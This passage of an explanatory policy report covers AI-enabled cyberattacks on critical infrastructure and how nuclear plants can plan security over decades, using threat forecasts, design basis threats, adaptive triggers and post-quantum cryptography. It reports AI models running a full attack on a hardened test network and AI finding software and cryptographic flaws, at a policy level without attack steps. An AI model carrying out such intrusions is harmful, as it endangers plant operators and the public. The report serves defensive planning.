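|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone develops fully automated advanced attacks, from start to finish | May 2025 | 2027 | unlikely | 25–35% |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or don't change | May 2025 | 2027 | realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Attackers use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, across critical infrastructure | 2026 | 2028 | likely | 55–75% |
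| Russia, China and other states use AI routinely in cyber operations | November 2026 | 2028 | highly likely | 80–90% |
| Criminals or states use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure | November 2026 | 2028 | highly likely | 80–90% |

The first two come from an assessment in which the NCSC also expected skilled hackers to "remain in the loop" until 2027. The third comes from a lecture by its chief executive, Richard Horne, at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, which summarised it in *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The last two come from the NCSC's annual review and the assessment published with it, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which covers the period to 2028.

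The AI Security Institute's December result casts doubt on the first forecast. Two models carried out an attack on a hardened network from start to finish without human involvement, more than a year before the end of 2027. The result doesn't settle the question, because the forecast was about advanced attacks in the real world, where there are defenders. An outcome with a 25% to 35% chance also isn't very surprising when it happens.

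The last forecast is less alarming for a nuclear plant than it may sound. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Milmo (2026), in *AI-powered malware ‘highly likely’ to be used to hack UK infrastructure*, explains that critical infrastructure includes hospitals, food suppliers and banks. An attack on one hospital would therefore be enough to make the forecast come true.

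The NCSC expects in its annual review that hostile groups' aims will stay much the same while AI increases their speed, scale and efficiency (NCSC, *The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). It thinks attackers will mostly use AI to improve existing techniques, not to find entirely new weaknesses (Associated Press, in ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, 2026). That may be right about most attackers, but the best models can already do more. In October, researchers used AI to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind almost 70% of the world's websites.

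The published numbers don't yet show a surge in cyber incidents. According to O'Sullivan (2026), in *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, the NCSC supported the victims of 337 incidents in the year to August 2026 and classed 80 as nationally significant. In its previous review, it counted 429 incidents and classed 204 as nationally significant. A change in how the NCSC sorts incidents could explain part of the fall. Horne's warning of an "unprecedented rise" was about the months ahead, not the past year.

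In August 2026 American officials warned that hackers were using an AI-written program against a device common in critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026). The device had played a key part in a series of attacks on American water systems. A security specialist told Axios with medium confidence that the same group was behind attacks in Britain.

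The main public document on threats to nuclear plants is the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the open version of a classified assessment. Earlier editions had separate entries for physical and cyber attacks on civil nuclear sites. In *UK’s nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats*, Pashby (2026) reports that the new edition combines them in a single entry among threats from states. According to the entry, AI can automate cyberattacks and "lower the barrier for entry".

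Its scenario is mild. An attack interrupts a plant's normal operation while investigators confirm that the systems critical to safety and security are unaffected. EDF, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, told Pashby that this is not a safety accident and that the interruption doesn't result directly from the attack. The company has an interest in saying so, but the earlier register had a similar scenario. In the Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack* entry, the operator carries out a controlled shutdown as a precaution, and the national grid temporarily loses the plant's electricity. For physical attacks, the regulator requires nuclear power sites to show they can defeat "very advanced attacks", according to the Cabinet Office's *Conventional attack* entry.

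The strongest official statement about pace is in *The AI shift in cyber risk*, by the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). They expected the most advanced models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Unlike Nilsson, they specified whose expectations they meant, but they also gave no figures. In December, Peter Haigh argued in an NCSC blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, that the progress of these models changes the risk for every organisation. The post's title is blunter than anything in the annual review from a month earlier.

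### What defenders gain

Almost everything that helps an attacker find a weakness also helps the owner find it first. If a typical attack on a company's network with GPT-6.2 Astra costs $168, the company could run the same test on a copy of that network every week for less than $9,000 a year. Human specialists usually test a site once or twice a year. The company can also give the model its plans and passwords, which an outside attacker would have to discover.

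OpenAI and Anthropic have given some companies access to their most powerful models before release, to help them find serious faults. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Milmo that AI can help people find and patch flaws, but that attackers will find them first if defenders lack access. Defenders with early access can start this work months before the same ability reaches open-weight models.

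How much the head start is worth depends on how quickly they repair what they find. For a flaw that both sides know about,

days exposed = days to repair it − days attackers need to exploit it

Suppose an owner takes 60 days to repair a flaw and attackers need 90 to work out how to use it. The owner is never exposed. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 10 days, the owner is exposed for 50. If AI also helps cut the repair time to 20 days, the exposure falls to 10. Owners can often repair a website in hours, as many did after the PHP discovery, although O'Sullivan reports that Edinburgh's council had to take its site offline. But the operator of a nuclear plant can change some equipment only when the reactor is shut down, and must first show that the change is safe.

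AI could also improve detection at the fence. Suppose cameras and sensors raise 200 false alarms a day, from causes such as animals and wind, and staff spend two minutes checking each. That takes more than six and a half hours a day. If software correctly dismisses 95% of them, staff have 10 left to check, which takes 20 minutes, and they can confirm a real alarm sooner. But the software could also dismiss real intruders. If it dismisses 5% of real alarms at a site that used to detect 95% of intruders, the detection rate falls to about 90%. The site would gain only if the benefit of a quicker response outweighed the missed detections, which it could measure in exercises.

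In April 2026 the British government announced £90 million over three years for cybersecurity, and Security Minister Dan Jarvis asked leading AI companies to help build AI defences for critical infrastructure, according to a Reuters report by Tabahriti (2026). In October the government added £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses across the economy and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a plan to develop AI agents that autonomously detect and respond to attacks. O'Sullivan also describes a bill that would make regulated organisations report significant incidents to the NCSC within 24 hours, so that others could be warned sooner.

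An agent that responds to attacks on its own would provide what the AI Security Institute's test lacked. It could disconnect a machine within seconds, at any hour, while a person might take much longer to read the alert. But it could also disconnect the wrong machine, which in a plant might interrupt production or confuse the operators. In the register's scenario, a plant stops normal operation until someone has checked it, so a false alarm can be expensive even when nothing is damaged.

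Finding weaknesses protects a site only if someone then fixes them. In November 2023 criminals used ransomware to cripple the computer systems of Comhairle nan Eilean Siar, the council for Scotland's Western Isles. An official report later found that many of the weaknesses the criminals exploited had been identified in 2021–22, and that the council had never fixed them.

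## How should a security plan lasting decades allow for this pace?

A security plan lasting decades should not depend on a single forecast of AI. Planners can choose barriers that work against almost any attacker, leave room to upgrade other defences, and agree in advance on what would make them change the plan. They usually start from a site's design basis threat (DBT), which describes the attackers the site must be able to defeat. A state can revise its DBT as AI improves, but the United States took more than five years to revise its own after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

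### How a state writes a design basis threat

The IAEA's 2021 guide sets out five steps. The state decides who is responsible for what. Its intelligence agencies, police, armed forces and nuclear regulator then assess the threats to nuclear sites together. Officials use that assessment to write a design basis threat (DBT), and the regulator sends it to the operators, who design their security to defeat the attacks it describes. After that, the authorities keep both the assessment and the DBT up to date.

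Officials write the DBT by starting with every credible adversary in the assessment. They remove those that could not cause an unacceptable release of radioactivity, and those with neither the motive nor the intention to do so. They should not remove an adversary just because a site's present defences would stop it, since the operator might later take those defences away. They then sort the rest into types, such as criminals or terrorists, and give each type skills and equipment that one group could realistically have, rather than the worst features of every group combined.

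Officials then adjust the result. They usually assume attackers have greater abilities if the evidence is uncertain or if they want defences to stay effective as the threat changes, but may assume lesser abilities to limit cost. They also fit the description to the site and ask other affected bodies for comments. The authority the state has put in charge makes the final decision.

The DBT also divides responsibility between the operator, which must be able to defeat attackers up to that level, and the state, which deals with anything stronger. If AI makes attackers more capable, the state can raise the DBT, which puts the cost on the operator, or cover the difference with its own police, armed forces and cybersecurity staff.

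The IAEA suggests a review every 12 to 18 months. A review can also follow a new law, a change at the site, a request from an operator or an event anywhere in the world that changes officials' view of the threat. When a new ability needs an immediate response, officials can act before they revise anything. They can prepare by agreeing on several threat levels, each with extra measures for operators to introduce. The IAEA also wants assessors to consider credible abilities that no attacker has yet shown, because a system built only for known threats might fail against later ones.

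### Review intervals and lead times in the United States

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates American civilian nuclear plants and has had design basis threats (DBTs) in its regulations since 1979. One covers sabotage that would release radioactivity, and the other theft of material that could go into a nuclear weapon. According to the NRC's *Threat Assessment*, NRC staff review the threat every 12 months and report to the commissioners who run the agency. If new information casts doubt on a DBT, the staff tell the commissioners immediately.

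Requirements that are reviewed every year can still take years to change. After the attacks of 2001, the NRC first ordered plants to meet tougher requirements and later turned similar ones into a general rule. *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2007) records the commissioners' approval. The IAEA took about as long to revise its guidance, counting from the proposal that began the revision, *Development, Use and Maintenance of Threat Assessment and Design Basis Threat* (IAEA, 2016).

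| Change | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC orders on the DBT | attacks of September 2001 | April 2003 | almost 20 months |
| NRC general rule on the DBT | attacks of September 2001 | January 2007 | 5 years 4 months |
| IAEA guide to writing a DBT | proposal of March 2016 | May 2021 | 5 years 2 months |

Sites then need time to comply. The US Department of Energy, which protects its own nuclear sites, revised its design basis threat (DBT) four times between 2003 and 2008. Kirkham and Kuperman (2013) reported in *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack* that in 2013 the department's sites still had to meet the 2003 version while they planned for the 2008 one, which had no deadline.

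An American reactor's first licence runs for 40 years, and the NRC can renew it for 20 years at a time. Over 60 years, a state that followed the IAEA's interval would review its DBT between 40 and 60 times, but a plant's walls and layout would mostly stay as built.

In June 2026 the NRC proposed loosening its security rules. Under its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a plant's security would still have to meet the DBT. But operators would no longer have to review their security programmes every 24 months or keep at least ten armed responders. Each guard would take part in a mock attack every three years instead of every year. The NRC estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years.

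Operators would instead time their reviews according to risk. A careful operator could hold one soon after a new AI model appeared, without waiting the full 24 months. But the rule would no longer set a latest date, so a less careful operator could put its review off.

### Criticisms of the method

Kirkham and Kuperman, of the University of Texas, describe several weaknesses in the DBT method. One is that it treats the attacker's plans as fixed, when a stronger defence in one place may send attackers to another. Suppose a site has three ways in, and attacks through them would succeed 30%, 10% and 10% of the time. Cutting the 30% to 10% makes the site safer, but cutting it further to 1% doesn't, because an attacker can choose either of the other two.

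The method also neglects how likely each attack is. The NRC modelled it in the 1970s on the "design basis accident", the worst accident a reactor's builders had to prepare for. Engineers later added estimates of how likely each accident was, but the DBT continued to focus on the most severe attack. Critics think this draws money away from defending against attacks that are less severe but more likely.

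Critics also complain that governments reduce the official threat to what operators can afford. The advocacy group Public Citizen argued in a legal brief that the NRC should not base the DBT on what a private guard force can reasonably defeat. Kirkham and Kuperman similarly want one DBT for every American site where an attack could be catastrophic, with the government providing whatever protection the operators can't.

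Even with regular reviews, officials may disagree about what a new technology means for security. In April 2019 the Energy Department's inspector general recommended that the department update its security for small drones, and the department began to revise its DBT. The NRC's own assessment led to no action, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Decision Leaves U.S. Nuclear Plants Vulnerable to Terrorist Drones*. The two agencies protect different kinds of site, so both could have been right.

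The main alternative comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what an opponent does. Defenders would estimate what an attacker could expect to gain from each target, then spend money where that gain was highest. The estimate depends on the attack's chance of success, the damage it would do and how much the attacker values that damage, and defenders can't measure any of these well. The usual models also assume that attackers know the defences, but al-Qaeda dropped the idea of attacking a nuclear plant partly because its planners wrongly believed that the airspace was restricted. Kirkham and Kuperman conclude that game theory might not produce better decisions than the DBT does.

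The IAEA defends the DBT on practical grounds, saying that it gives engineers a definite opponent to design against, gives inspectors a standard to test the result by, and makes clear what the operator must do. AI makes the critics' complaint about adaptable attackers more serious, since attackers can use a good model to look for weak points with little effort. It also makes probabilities harder to estimate, which weakens the case for replacing the DBT with a method that needs them.

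### Five years of doubling

Each of the two revisions in the table took a little over five years. How much AI would improve in that time depends on the doubling time. The doubling times of seven and four months are close to METR's two estimates for the time horizon, 196 and 131 days. A doubling time of 14 months is half the speed of seven. The last column starts from a time horizon of 12 hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, with 40 hours to a working week and 2,000 to a working year.

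| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 18 months | Growth in 5 years | A 12-hour time horizon after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 2.4-fold | about 20-fold | 6 working weeks |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 6-fold | about 380-fold | 2.3 working years |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 23-fold | about 33,000-fold | almost 200 working years |

No regulator can write one requirement to cover both 20-fold and 33,000-fold growth. Choosing the middle figure wouldn't help, because it could be 20 times too high or 86 times too low. A doubling time of 131 days gives about 16,000-fold growth over five years, and simply rounding it down to four months doubles that figure.

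More frequent reviews reduce the uncertainty but don't remove it. Over the 12 months between annual reviews, the slowest and fastest rates produce results that differ by a factor of about four and a half, compared with almost 1,700 over five years. A DBT that officials can change within a year is therefore much more useful than a better five-year forecast.

A doubling on a benchmark also need not double the danger. Suppose an attack has a computer stage that succeeds 10% of the time and a physical stage that succeeds 5% of the time. If the two are independent, the whole attack succeeds 0.5% of the time. AI that made the computer stage certain to succeed would raise this tenfold, to 5%, whether AI's ability had grown 20-fold or 33,000-fold. Further improvement in hacking could not raise it any higher.

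Danger can also rise faster than the benchmark. On the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network, OpenAI's models went from always failing to always succeeding within months. A site might see no change in risk for years and then lose a barrier when one model is released. Planners therefore need to know which of their barriers AI can defeat, and they can't learn that from a growth rate.

### Planning without a reliable forecast

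Suppose a plant must replace the electronic system that controls its doors and alarms. Approval, purchase and installation will take five years, and the system must then work for 20. Four planning methods can help the plant's owner without requiring a forecast of AI over those 25 years.

#### Assumption-based planning

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed this method for the US Army. Planners list the assumptions a plan depends on and pick out those that could fail during its life. For each of these, they choose a warning sign to watch for, an action that helps keep the assumption true, and a preparation in case it fails.

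The plan for the doors might assume that a skilled team needs months to find an unknown flaw in the control software. The AI Security Institute's result is a strong warning sign that this will not stay true. To help keep the assumption true, the owner could require the supplier to use AI to search for flaws throughout the 20 years and to repair them within days. In case it fails anyway, the owner could fit mechanical locks that guards can use with the electronic system switched off.

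#### Adaptive pathways

Planners who use adaptive pathways draw up several sequences of measures and agree what would trigger a switch between them. Britain's Environment Agency took this approach in its Thames Estuary 2100 plan for London's flood defences. It monitors sea level and other indicators, and can bring works forward or delay them as the evidence changes.

The plant could set a similar trigger. Every three months, staff would run the best open-weight model against an isolated copy of the door system and record how far it got. If it reached a set point, they would have to cut all remote access to the real system, and if it got further, the plant would put extra guards on the doors. The IAEA's agreed threat levels already provide a way to introduce such measures quickly.

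The trigger has to come early enough. If a measure takes L months to introduce and the attacker's ability doubles every d months, then

trigger level = dangerous level / 2^(L/d)

If ability doubles every four months, a measure that takes three months must start when ability reaches 59% of the dangerous level, and one that takes a year must start at 12.5%. A five-year replacement would have to start at 0.003%, when nobody could tell the warning from noise. Triggers therefore suit quick measures, and the owner has to decide on slow measures without them.

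#### Spare capacity

The owner can also pay now to make later changes cheaper, by installing extra cable ducts, more electrical power and control units that staff can replace one at a time. Suppose this adds $1 million to the project, while the same work ten years later would cost $10 million. Without discounting future costs, the spare capacity would be worth buying if the chance of needing it was above 10%. At the yearly discount rates the NRC uses in its estimates, 3% and 7%, that threshold rises to about 13% and 20%, respectively.

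The IAEA similarly advises that a state may choose to design new sites for a tougher attacker than its current assessment describes, to avoid expensive changes once the plant is running. Today's American reactors illustrate the problem, since the NRC acknowledges that their builders did not consider security in the initial design.

#### Defences that don't depend on the attacker's skill

Some defences work equally well against a novice and an expert. A door that two people must open with mechanical keys stays shut however good the attacker's software is. A one-way data link, whose hardware can send signals out of the control system but not back in, blocks commands from the outside network. These defences can still fail if two employees cooperate with an attacker or someone carries malicious software past the link on a memory stick.

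Removing the target is more reliable still. The US Department of Energy has taken weapons-usable material out of many countries, partly because some could not afford to protect it where it was. Builders of a power plant can sometimes achieve much the same through design. The NRC's proposed rule would exempt an operator from the rest of the agency's main physical protection rule if the operator showed that the attackers in the DBT could not cause a release above the dose limit, even with no guards, alarms or action by staff. Rules on computer security and staff screening could still apply.

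That exemption should depend on why the release is impossible. Better AI makes no difference if there is too little radioactive material to cause one. But if the release is impossible only because the attackers in the DBT lack the necessary skill, the exemption is valid only as long as the DBT is right about what attackers can do.

### Cryptography

Cryptographers have already had to plan for a breakthrough whose date nobody knew. The mathematician Michele Mosca put their problem in one inequality. A secret is at risk if

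x + y > z

where x is how many years it must stay secret, y is how many years its owner needs to move to a new code, and z is how many years will pass before someone can break the old one. The owner will keep using the old code until the move is complete, so the last message in it must stay safe for another x years after that.

| Information | x | y | The old code must last more than |
|---|---|---|---|
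| Door code that changes daily | almost 0 | 5 years | 5 years |
| A site's security plan | 30 years | 5 years | 35 years |
| A state secret with a 75-year limit | 75 years | 5 years | 80 years |

An attacker can copy an encrypted security plan today and keep it until there is a way to read it, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) notes that the United States protects some information for 50 or 75 years and the designs of weapons of mass destruction indefinitely.

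The quantum threat to encryption has been known since 1994, when the mathematician Peter Shor published a method by which a large quantum computer could break the most widely used codes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a competition for replacements in 2015 and published the first standards in August 2024. In March 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to finish switching to the new codes by 2035. If a plant finishes then and its plans must stay secret for 30 years, its old codes must remain unbroken until 2065.

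An organization planning decades ahead should move its long-lived secrets to new codes first unless it is confident that nobody will break the old ones for almost 40 years, and few cryptographers would promise that. It doesn't have to forecast when quantum computers will arrive to see this risk.

#### How AI changes the calculation

AI could shorten z by finding better attacks. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, explains why code-breaking suits AI. Six experts at $20,000 a month each might produce one promising idea a year, at a cost of over a million dollars. The paper estimates that AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms for a few hundred dollars. If a thousand cost $300, each attempt would cost 30 cents and be worth making even with about one five-millionth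 of the human team's chance of success. The comparison is rough, since most of the algorithms would be worthless, but a computer can discard bad ones cheaply.

A year later AI produced a serious result in this field. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, the basis of NIST's main replacement codes. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is easy with the key but takes an enormous search without it. Many codes use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make the keys smaller but may also help an attacker.

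One of the papers describes a new attack on certain problems involving structured lattices. It would run on a quantum computer in quasi-polynomial time, which grows far more slowly than exponential time. For a problem of size n, an exponential attack might take 2^n steps and a quasi-polynomial one n^(log₂ n). If n is 1,024, the first takes 2^1,024 steps and the second 2^100. Even 2^100 steps is far more than any computer could complete, so an attack can be a major advance in theory without breaking any system in use.

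The other three papers support the security of some lattice systems, as The Record reported in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), so defenders also gained from this research. A code that has withstood an intensive AI search for weaknesses deserves more trust than one tested only by people.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break NIST's standards ML-KEM, which protects keys, and ML-DSA, which provides digital signatures. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advises organisations to continue the move. On 3 December NIST said it remained confident in its standards.

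In the same week, American officials urged organisations to move faster because of other, still unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's.

The officials' advice makes sense even though AI may eventually weaken the new codes too. Waiting for a code that no future AI could break would leave secrets under the old ones, which already have a known weakness. To protect themselves, owners can encrypt information with an old and a new code together, so that an attacker has to break both and z becomes the date when the second of them fails. They can also buy systems that make the code easy to replace, which shortens y for the next change of code. If y falls from ten years to two, the old code can fail eight years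 sooner without exposing the secret.

Neither protects a secret that an attacker has already copied under a weak code. Some devices also can't change their code. The plant's door controllers might use a digital signature to check that a software update comes from the supplier. An attacker can't forge that signature until someone breaks the code, so x is zero and the owner only has to finish the move before then. But if the manufacturer has built the check into the chip, y is the time it takes to replace every controller.

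### Does AI upset defence timetables?

Generous and colleagues apply the same worry to defence as a whole. They describe "two separate clocks", one for developing weapons and defences and one for scientific progress. Planners have relied on the two keeping pace with each other, and Generous and colleagues argue that AI will end this. Construction of the US Navy's first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should end in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late this century. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take ten years.

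In three fields, AI has already produced results much sooner than older trends would have. At the pace of progress from 1994 to 2016, predictions of the most complex protein structures would not have reached the accuracy of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold until the 2070s. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times as fast as conventional methods, a gain that faster computers alone would not have delivered until about 2045. Another AI system identified almost 400,000 new stable materials. At the earlier rate of 2,500 a year, finding that many would have taken more than a century.

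These are some of AI's best results in science, so they show what is possible more than what is typical. They also concern calculation, and predicting that a material will be stable takes much less time than making it, testing it and building a factory to produce it.

Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times as fast by 2030. The following decade would then bring a century of progress at the earlier rate. By 2040, before the last of the new submarines had entered service, the technology for detecting them would be about fifty years ahead of what their designers had expected by the end of the submarines' lives.

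The tenfold figure is an assumption, and it has to apply to the whole process. If AI can't shorten a share f of the work and makes the rest s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Suppose building sensors and testing them at sea takes half of the development time. If the other half becomes ten times as fast, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times as fast, and ten years bring 18 years of progress at the old pace instead of 100. If building and testing take only a fifth of the time, ten years bring 36 years of progress. Either figure would still matter for a submarine meant to serve for decades, but navies would have far longer to respond than if all the work became ten times as fast.

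Jason Pruet is an author of both papers, so they are not independent warnings, and OpenAI sells the technology they describe. But the OpenAI paper acknowledges its limits, reporting that none of the senior officials and researchers Pruet and colleagues interviewed felt able to predict the future with confidence. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told them that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. Attackers also have difficulty absorbing AI, which is another reason a new ability doesn't become a new threat at once.

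Overreacting can also waste money and create new weaknesses. American nuclear companies spent more than $2 billion on security improvements in the decade after 2001, or about $19 million for each of the country's 104 reactors. A regulator that planned for 33,000-fold growth could demand far more spending and still choose the wrong defence, since money spent on thicker walls can't also pay for software repairs. New equipment brings its own risks. A camera system that uses AI to recognise intruders is another network to defend, and extra locks can slow down firefighters and reactor operators in an emergency.

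Pruet and colleagues warn that a country could invest in the wrong kind of AI and fall behind rivals that chose better. But they fear that uncertainty has produced "a period of false stability", in which expensive preparations always seem premature. Generous and colleagues note a long-standing reluctance to pay for protection against threats that may never appear.

Long-range forecasts for AI differ by more than twenty years, and better ones may not arrive in time to help. Pruet and colleagues argue that much of the debate is now about whether far more capable AI is two years away or ten, and that institutions change too slowly for the difference to matter much. Their argument holds for a plant's layout, its spare cable ducts and the codes that protect its plans, which have to suit either case. But the difference does matter for remote access to the doors. An owner who expects such AI in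 two years should cut off that access now, while one who expects it in ten can reasonably wait for the next quarterly test.
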